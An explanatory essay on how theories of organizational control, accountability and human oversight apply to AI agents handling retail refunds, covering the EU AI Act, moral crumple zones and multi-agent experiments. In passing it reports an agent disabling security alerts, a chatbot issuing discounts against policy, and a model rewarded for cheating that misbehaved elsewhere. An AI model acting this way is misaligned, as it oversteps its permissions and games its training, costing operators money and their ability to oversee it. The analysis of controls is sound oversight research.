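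The theory's main claim is that control enables people to prevent bad results and accountability motivates them to do so. An employee who must answer for decisions she can't understand or change is motivated to prevent bad results but unable to. If a supplier can change the model but owes nobody an explanation, it may lack the motivation. The two problems are often connected, because whoever has control can shift accountability to someone who has no control, such as by requiring the customer's staff to approve every action.

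Some older studies cited by Grote and colleagues support the link. They found that accountability causes less stress when people have more control over their work, and that it reduces biases in their decisions only if they understand those biases. Threatening to dismiss a reviewer will therefore not help her notice an error that looks correct.

Systems that learn make it harder to keep control and accountability together. The theory distinguishes three levels of what it calls autonomous adaptivity:

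| How far the system adapts on its own | Who controls the results | Who should answer for them |
|---|---|---|
| Low: a programmed system, or a trained one with few parameters | Users, if they can understand it and make the final decision | Users |
| Medium: a trained system with many parameters that developers have frozen | Developers in part, by setting the conditions of use; users in part at best | Developers |
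| High: a deep neural network that keeps learning from new data | Developers in part, through testing, monitoring and limits on use; users not at all | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers have too little control |

Holding developers accountable for a system they only partly control gives them a reason to use the influence they have, even if it may seem unfair. They can stop the system from changing once it is accurate enough. They can also restrict it to an "operating envelope", for example by letting a face-recognition system trained only on well-lit photographs judge only such photographs. If senior managers insist on releasing a system that its developers can't adequately test, the managers become accountable, since they could have waited.

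The refund agents don't fit neatly into one row. The supplier may freeze the model between versions, but the agents' memories and instructions change every day. The retailer also has more control than the middle row describes, because it chooses what the agents may do and whether to use them. A reasonable division would hold the supplier responsible for a model that misreads photographs, and the retailer responsible for letting that model pay out 5,000 dollars without review.

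### Negotiating with a more powerful supplier

Grote and colleagues propose that developers, users and their managers settle such divisions by negotiation, starting when they define the problem the system is meant to solve and continuing as they learn from using it. They recommend "integrative" negotiation, in which the parties look for gains for both sides, over "distributive" negotiation, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This requires the parties to share information, try to see the problem from each other's position, and accept accountability as a common norm.

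In their most encouraging example, researchers worked with a public health agency on a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they gave the agency more control by choosing a model that everyone involved could understand over more complex ones that were slightly more accurate.

The retailer and its supplier could make a similar bargain about information. The supplier could announce changes to the model in advance and share its test results for each type of claim, while the retailer could send back the cases the agents got wrong. Both would benefit from fewer errors. But they also have to decide who pays when a faulty model loses 57,600 dollars over a weekend, and goodwill helps much less with that decision because every dollar the supplier avoids paying comes from the retailer.

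The parties also differ in power. Grote and colleagues describe how Tesla resisted the US road safety regulator's attempts to learn exactly how its Autopilot worked, and how Uber refuses to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and evaluate their performance. They hope that powerful companies will give up some control once they see that cooperation produces better results for everyone. This hope is the weakest part of the theory, because a company that can leave others to bear the consequences of its failures may not be better off cooperating. The Covid-19 researchers were building a tool for one agency that shared their aim. A retailer that rents a general-purpose model is one customer among many, and its main bargaining power is its ability to choose another supplier or a simpler system.

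Grote and colleagues present six propositions but have not tested them. They focus on the companies directly involved, partly because it is hard for regulation to keep up with fast-moving technology. They accept, however, that regulators can help build a culture of accountability.

Law can give the weaker party some of the information it couldn't obtain by bargaining. The EU's AI Act sets especially strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. If a customer turns an existing system into a high-risk one and so takes on the legal duties of its provider, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing. The amendment adds fines for breaking either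 duty.

However, the original provider has no duty to help such a customer if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers with good lawyers will probably include this statement.

### The moral crumple zone

When companies don't settle who is accountable, the person closest to the accident often takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on a person who had limited control.

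One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, without the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling it. One of them raised the nose. The plane began to stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and the remedy was to lower the nose.

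The design of the plane made this harder to see. When the nose was too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

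The French investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the system's feedback, the crew's responses and their training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish notes that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mostly monitor the automation, so they had little practice at taking over. Certification rules also contributed, because they count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered at fault.

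The pilots could have saved the plane by lowering the nose and keeping it there. Elish accepts that their actions mattered but objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the controls, trained the crew and wrote the rules.

A court has since shifted the blame much further than she proposed. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to the German broadcaster DW. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had made some careless errors but seeing no indisputable causal link to the accident (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The ruling is not final, because both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) argues that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions and the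 investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

The convictions show that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, though they do not refute Elish, who was writing about public blame, not legal liability. The ruling also came 17 years after the crash, and the maximum fine of 225,000 euros for each company is trivial for businesses of their size.

Operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, are more likely after a sudden, highly publicized accident, when people assign blame before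 anyone has investigated.

At the refund desk, the employee who approves 80 decisions an hour is most at risk of being blamed. If she approves an email that sends a customer's address to a stranger, the log will contain her name, the time and her click. She had the authority to reject it, but her manager set the pace, and the supplier designed a screen on which that email looked like hundreds of harmless ones. The retailer could make a later inquiry fairer by recording how many decisions were waiting, how long she had for each, and what the screen displayed.

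### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes this kind of human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or ignore it. They must also be able to stop it safely and "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For most remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

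Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. In the theory's terms, Article 14 is meant to provide transparency and influence, and Article 26 gives both to particular people, who may also become easier to blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* observes that if a system causes harm, how far the assigned person followed the provider's instructions will matter.

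These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The July amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed the start to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union cited delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities as reasons for changing the Act.

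Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old systems, but gives them a reason to avoid improvements that would bring those systems under the Act.

These rules would probably not cover the refund desk, because refunds for broken kettles are not on the list of sensitive uses. If the retailer also let its agents decide which customers could buy on credit or which clerks to dismiss, the rules would probably apply to those decisions.

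### Whether oversight duties protect flawed systems

Requiring human oversight can do harm if the oversight does not work. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

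His first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Besides automation bias, he cites police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Officials who disagree with an algorithm often make matters worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

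His second, more original objection is that the policy makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a tool for predicting reoffending was imperfect, but allowed courts to consider its scores in sentencing because judges could use their discretion. This shifts some responsibility from the agency that bought the tool and the company that sold it to the official who uses it. The official who takes the blame, Elish's "crumple zone", therefore also becomes part of the legal justification for using the system.

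The best reply to Green is that Article 14 requires more than the policies he criticizes most strongly. Its oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so a person's presence does not excuse a bad system. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment about a specific prediction or decision, but Article 14 also covers monitoring the whole system and stopping it. Someone who would miss one bad refund among 640 might still notice that refusals had doubled since yesterday. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so even his evidence on individual decisions is not all negative.

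This reply only partly succeeds. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't prevent it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) likewise questions the Act's claim that oversight makes it possible to regulate AI systems. A company could provide a trained employee, a clear screen and a stop button, and still have no evidence that the employee notices errors.

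Green would keep human oversight and allow government algorithms, but he wants an agency to meet two requirements before using one. It would first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get approval after a public review. Public review would be excessive for 40-dollar refunds, but the retailer could adopt the first step. Before relying on its reviewers, it could measure how many planted errors they catch and require a senior manager to sign the result. That manager would then be accountable for the decision to rely on them, and the retailer would need to repeat the measurement each time the supplier replaced the model.

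## How control scholars propose to change the model

The senior manager can judge how good the reviewers are by counting the planted errors they catch, but she can't work out from that count how many bad refunds get through, because a software supervisor, a spending cap and a random sample also stop some of them. A control that works well alone may also add little to the others. Some scholars of organizational control therefore want to study controls in combination. Others start from the act of delegating a task, or redefine what it means to be in control. They also disagree about how far a theory of human organizations applies to groups of AI agents.

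### Controls in combination

Kreutzer and Walter (2024), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Control*, argue that remote work, temporary and freelance work, gig work arranged by online platforms, and the replacement of human managers by algorithms have undermined the assumptions of classic control theory. Classic theorists assumed that controllers are human, that workers know more about their own work than managers do (information asymmetry), that employment is stable and hierarchical, and that workers share loyalties and norms. They also assumed that workers perceive controls as managers intend them.

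The refund desk fits few of these assumptions. Its agents have no loyalties, software may supervise them, and an agent can misread an instruction, as OpenAI's agent did when it disabled security alerts. The retailer also has a complete record of their actions, which a manager of clerks never has. But Kreutzer and Walter warn that information grows faster than people's capacity to process it. They cite Herbert Simon's point that an organization designed for a shortage of information may be badly designed for a shortage of attention.

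Control scholars' main criticism of earlier research is that it mostly estimated the effect of one control at a time. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows why this can mislead. Human approval stopped 143 commands by itself, but only 6 beyond those the classifier stopped. Averaging the two situations would give an estimate of about 75, which is wrong for both. Kreutzer and Walter call controls like these substitutes.

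Other controls are complements, which do more together than separately. For example, a 24-hour hold on refunds saves no money by itself, but it gives a reviewer who finds an error in her sample time to cancel the payments.

Kreutzer and Walter propose to compare whole configurations of controls, and they expect that different configurations can produce equally good results. They describe controls along five dimensions:

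| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Target | Inputs, behaviour or outcomes |
| Formality | Formal or informal |
| Singularity | A single control or several together |
| Direction | By superiors, by peers, by the workers themselves or by outsiders |
| Style | Coercive or enabling |

Kreutzer and Walter (2025), in *Navigating Organizational Control in a New Era of Work*, give hotel guests and hospital patients as examples of outsiders who exercise control. The refund desk's customers could do the same, but they will report only wrongful refusals, not payments they should not have received. An enabling control gives guidance and makes responsibilities clear. For example, a refund tool that rejects a payment could also show the agent the clause that the payment would break.

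This approach would change how the retailer tests its controls. Suppose it is considering five: a software supervisor, human approval of every decision, an hourly cap, a random sample and a 24-hour hold. Switching each on or off gives 32 combinations, but testing the controls one at a time covers only six, including the one with no controls. The retailer could test many more combinations on old requests, which no company can do with a live workforce. Human reviewers would be the main expense. Half the combinations include human approval, and a reviewer who checks 80 decisions an hour needs 125 hours for 10,000 requests, so testing all 16 would take 2,000 hours.

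The evidence behind the proposal is extensive but concerns human workers. Kreutzer and Walter's meta-analysis covers 293 articles published between 1967 and 2022, with 310 independent samples and 110,585 observations. It broadly supports the main claims of control theory. It also found significant interactions between controls, both complementary and substitutive, which is good evidence that combinations matter when people do the work.

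Kreutzer and Walter's paper is much weaker evidence about which combinations of controls suit AI agents. They think controls work through monitoring, incentives and coordination, but the retailer can't motivate its agents with pay or promotion. One of the four kinds of outcome they study is human relations, which hardly matters when the worker is a program. The algorithms they discuss are mostly ones that control people, as at Uber and in Amazon's warehouses, although they suggest that their ideas could also help teams that include "non-human team members".

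### Delegation as the unit of analysis

In 2021, Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping argued that some information systems can now take on responsibility for tasks with ambiguous requirements. They said researchers should therefore study how people and systems delegate work to each other. Earlier research had mostly treated software as a passive tool.

Svensson and Keller explain the framework and apply it to chatbots in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*. A delegator transfers rights and responsibilities for a task to a proxy, and either can be a person or a system. Delegation has three mechanisms. In appraisal, each side assesses what the other can do, often compared with its own abilities. In distribution, they settle who gets which rights and responsibilities, by a simple transfer or by negotiating rules. Coordination is the monitoring and adjustment that follow, which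 take the delegator's time and attention. The outcome then affects the next appraisal.

At the refund desk, this would mean deciding separately for each kind of task what the agent should do, rather than how much autonomy it should have overall. The retailer could let an agent settle claims for broken goods on its own. For missing parcels, it could let the agent collect the courier's record and the customer's history but leave the decision to a clerk. If all 120 exceptions an hour were of this kind, and the collected evidence cut a clerk's work on each from five minutes to two, four clerks could handle them instead of ten. The agent would also be delegating when it passed the decision to the clerk, which is hard to describe in a theory where orders only go down the hierarchy.

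The framework includes two properties of the situation, observability and controllability, that resemble parts of Grote and colleagues' account of control. Observability is how well someone can understand a system's state from what is measured and known. Controllability is how far someone can change the inputs to get a particular output. Accountability usually stays with a person, even when the system is responsible for carrying out the task.

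Appraisal depends on seeing the right outcomes, which is difficult with refunds. Suppose the agents make 29 bad decisions a day, 20 wrongful payments and 9 wrongful refusals. If the retailer learns of errors only from complaints, it will hear of at most 9, because customers who were wrongly paid won't complain. It will then think the agents make less than a third of the mistakes they do. It may delegate more to them as a result, and the additional errors will be just as hard to see.

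Researchers have tested the framework only lightly. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 second-year students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. Rights and responsibilities always passed from the student to the chatbot, usually by direct transfer. The students did nearly all the coordination, although the chatbots occasionally asked for clarification. These results suggest two-way delegation was still mostly theoretical, at least with the chatbots of the time.

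Svensson and Keller coded only statements that matched the framework's existing categories, so their study could illustrate the framework but hardly contradict it. The interviewer also taught part of the course, and mistakes in a student project do little harm. In *To Delegate or Not to Delegate?*, Strunk, Banh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 articles and identified six factors that influence decisions to delegate, but described the research as still at an early stage.

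The framework's basic unit is one person and one system. This suits a student with a chatbot better than a retailer with 40 copies of the same model. A careless line in their shared prompt affects all 40 copies at once, and an employee who checked only one would not learn how far the error had spread.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) moves further from direct supervision. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. In this sense, a shepherd with a dog controls a flock because he can move it where he wants without directing each sheep. Likewise, a delivery company is in control if the parcels arrive on time, even though it influences its drivers through routes, constraints and bonuses and lets them decide how to drive and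 unload.

This is close to Ouchi's definition, in which control moves an organization towards its objectives. The main addition is that an organization must also be able to choose its objectives, which Ouchi largely took as given, and change them when circumstances change.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. The organization, or whoever else wants control, must be able to set and reset goals. It needs a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs Ashby's requisite variety, the capacity to respond to disturbances. Finally, the goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own and with each other.

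They write the judgement as a function:

$$f(g,s)\in\{\text{yes},\text{no}\}$$

A system $s$ gives control over a goal $g$ if $g$ is plausible and $s$ can reliably achieve it. The same system can therefore give control over one goal and not another. For example, an hourly cap gives the retailer control over its total spending but not over the share of refunds that go to the wrong people. If the goal is to pay every honest customer whose parcel went missing and nobody else, no system can reliably achieve it, because the retailer may never learn who was honest. It would have to choose a more attainable goal, such as answering every such claim within two days and treating similar customers alike.

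The retailer also has to check how often its control loop runs and whether people will use the powers they have. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year could not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If a night-shift employee has a stop button but needs permission from a sleeping manager to press it, the retailer cannot use that capacity until morning.

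Alignment and variety often conflict. An agent that can offer goodwill payments can respond better to unusual customers, but it has more ways to act against the retailer's interests. If agents could add up to 10 dollars to each of 1,200 requests an hour, the retailer would risk 12,000 dollars an hour. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. Tighter rules would reduce this risk but prevent some sensible responses.

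In this theory, a worker's goals need to align with the organization's only where they affect the work. A delivery company need not care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, provided he practises outside working hours. This is harder to apply to AI agents. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments showed that a model rewarded for cheating on one kind of task can misbehave on others. A tendency that seems irrelevant to refunds may also start to matter when the retailer gives its agents access to another system.

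Chin and colleagues offer many examples but no test of the theory, and they deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to be defined in each case. A retailer could therefore count as being in control by choosing easy goals. It might lose 960 dollars an hour to invalid claims and still meet its spending target. Control under this definition also depends on whose goals are used, since the retailer may fully control its spending while honest customers have almost no means of getting their money back. The definition helps state what a control should achieve, but someone still has to decide whether the goal is good enough.

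### Whether organization theory applies to groups of agents

All these proposals borrow from theories about people or organizations. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) want engineers to borrow much more, using organization theory to design groups of agents, decide how large they should be, and manage them.

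Xian and colleagues suggest building AI agents with the habits of organizations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. These organizations tend to look constantly for possible failures, avoid oversimplifying, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to expertise over rank in a crisis. Xian and colleagues also propose specialized agents, such as compliance officers, that criticize the work of others. At a refund desk, one agent might settle claims while another looked for possible mistakes in the settlements.

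Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of agents only a "partial organizational analogue". Like people, agents have to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, but motivation, trust and moral responsibility do not hold them together. Their behaviour depends on what Liu calls context architecture: prompts, memory, records, tools, permissions and automatic checks. Each handoff between agents can lose or distort information, and somebody has to check it. Liu calls this burden contextual transaction cost.

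At the refund desk, Liu would therefore begin with what the agents pass to each other. If the first agent sends only the summary "photograph confirms damage", a compliance agent cannot tell whether the kettle is broken, so it needs the photograph as well. Liu also proposes an "interface organization", which specifies what evidence must accompany the agents' work, what they may do, and where a person has to decide. If the retailer had designed one, it would also have had a place to record the rules that otherwise become rule debt.

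The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Xian and colleagues accept that agents cannot simply adopt the structure of a human organization, and Liu uses organization theory throughout. They disagree about human practices that depended partly on motives agents lack. Xian and colleagues treat designing an agent's rewards as conceptually equivalent to motivating a worker, and expect management practices to work for agents once engineers adapt them. Liu expects arrangements that imitate human ones to do worse unless they also preserve evidence and reduce errors in handing work over.

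Whether a management practice will work with agents depends on why it works among people. When a manager sends back a faulty report, she tells the employee what is wrong, and she also has authority over the employee's pay and career. The practice should work with agents too if the information produces most of the improvement. But if the improvement comes mainly from the employee's wish to keep her job or do it well, a manager agent may add cost with little improvement.

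#### What the experiments have found

Liu tested seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks. A hierarchy with a manager scored 7.92 points lower on efficiency than a single agent, and a committee that debated scored 12.69 points lower. Agents that shared a record of the task and its evidence scored 7.60 points higher. However, Liu assumed that handing over information is a greater burden in interdependent and ambiguous tasks, and the efficiency score included that burden, so the results partly reflect Liu's assumptions.

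Liu's 80 runs with real models included no hierarchy or committee. With commercial models, a single agent scored 92.04 for quality and 81.44 for efficiency, while agents with a shared record scored 94.06 and 45.11. With weaker open models, passing work along a chain of agents raised quality from 68.60 to 76.18. Each figure comes from only 8 or 12 runs, so the results mainly show that extra agents can improve quality without improving it enough to justify the lost efficiency.

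Other researchers have found mixed results when comparing hierarchies of agents with flat groups. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, arranged agents like a company, with executives who planned, workers who drafted and reviewed, and a final compliance check. On two tests of reading and answering questions, this hierarchy beat a flat group with all three models tested. On a third test, of reasoning about long stories, it did better with one model and worse with the other two. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) reports that flat teams consistently did better on reasoning tasks. In *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), hierarchies designed by people outperformed those designed by language models, which suggests that human knowledge of organization can help once someone has decided to use a hierarchy.

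In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of coordinating agents in about 25,000 task runs. In the best method, agents worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method scored 14 per cent higher than one in which a central coordinator assigned the roles. Complete freedom worked badly in a smaller pilot because agents chose at the same time and duplicated each other's work. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with freely chosen roles than with fixed ones, but a weaker model did about 10 per cent worse.

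These comparisons changed several things at once. Dochkina's agents that worked in sequence could read everything earlier agents had finished, while those under a coordinator worked in parallel. The sequential agents may have done better because they had better information, not because they had no coordinator.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, came closer to isolating the effect of a manager's authority. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, once with a manager agent that could only comment and once with one that could also send work back, at most twice. The models, worker roles, tools and data were the same. A panel of five AI judges rated the reports from teams without this authority slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5 versus 4.62. The teams with it also used about 50% more tokens (the units of text a model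 processes).

The first drafts were statistically indistinguishable, so the difference arose in revision. When the manager sent a report back, the writer kept most of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". Final reports from these teams contained 53 per cent more such words. Agachan and colleagues interpret this as the writer complying without reconsidering the report, though some of the added caution may have been justified. Two human raters who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed about which kind was better.

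Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports only the second claim. The laptops' specifications could be verified, but 85 of the 86 reports got them completely right, so the managers had almost nothing to fix. The managers with authority also read the team's entire record, while the others read only the latest contribution, so the two groups did not have quite the same information.

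Luo and colleagues found that supervisors' messages changed agents' behaviour in simulated offices. But this does not show that authority improves the agents' work, or that it affects agents the way it affects people.

#### A test that could decide it

An experiment has to vary both the supervisor's authority and its information to separate their effects. The retailer could have a supervising agent review old refund decisions under four conditions. These would vary whether the supervisor can order a refund agent to reconsider or only comment, and whether it sees the original photograph and delivery record or only the refund agent's summary.

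If the original evidence reduced errors but the power to give orders did not, Liu's account would be the better guide. If orders reduced errors even when the evidence was the same, theories of human authority would apply more widely than Liu expects. Repeating the experiment with clerks would show whether people respond differently.

If the retailer chose difficult requests on which agents err 10 per cent of the time, it would need about 3,200 requests in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 8 per cent. Its 40 agents could settle all 12,800 requests in under 11 hours, while a clerk would need about 1,070 hours. The result would apply to only one model and one kind of work, but the agents' half of the experiment would be quick enough to repeat with other models and other kinds of work.

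### What each proposal requires

The proposals differ in what someone has to observe, who can intervene, and how much evidence supports them.

| Proposal | What someone must observe | Who can intervene | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and Walter: combinations of controls | Inputs, behaviour and outcomes, and how the controls affect one another | Superiors, peers, workers themselves, customers or algorithms | Extensively, but on human workers |
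| Baird and Maruping: delegation | What each party can do, how the task is progressing, and its outcome | Either party, though mostly the person in practice | Lightly, including 17 student interviews |
| Chin and colleagues: setting and achieving goals | Whether the goal is being met, and what threatens it | Anyone who can set the goal and has a system to achieve it | Examples only |
| Xian and colleagues: adapted organizational principles | Agents' failures, their interactions and the cost of adding more | Designers, users and specialized agents | No experiment of their own |
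| Liu: context and interfaces | What information and evidence pass between agents and to people | The people who answer for the work, helped by automatic checks and permissions | 8,000 simulated tasks and 80 runs with real models |

None of this evidence comes from a company that adopted one of the models to control agents in its daily work. Researchers are still developing such frameworks. In *Designing socio-technical controls for autonomous AI systems*, Nigam, Someh and colleagues (2025) announced a project to build one for businesses, drawing on research in information systems, management and engineering.

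The three approaches would have the retailer check different things when deciding whether employees should stop approving refunds for broken goods. Under Kreutzer and Walter's approach, it would compare errors with and without approval while keeping its other controls in place. Under Baird and Maruping's framework, it would compare the agents with its employees on these claims. Following Chin and colleagues, it would ask whether it could still meet its accuracy goal and whether it would notice if it did not.

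Ending employee approval of refunds could fail Liu's test even if it passed the other three. If the agents discard each photograph after paying, the manager accountable for the refunds has no evidence to examine when a customer or an auditor challenges one. The retailer would have to keep the photographs before it could safely let employees stop approving refunds.
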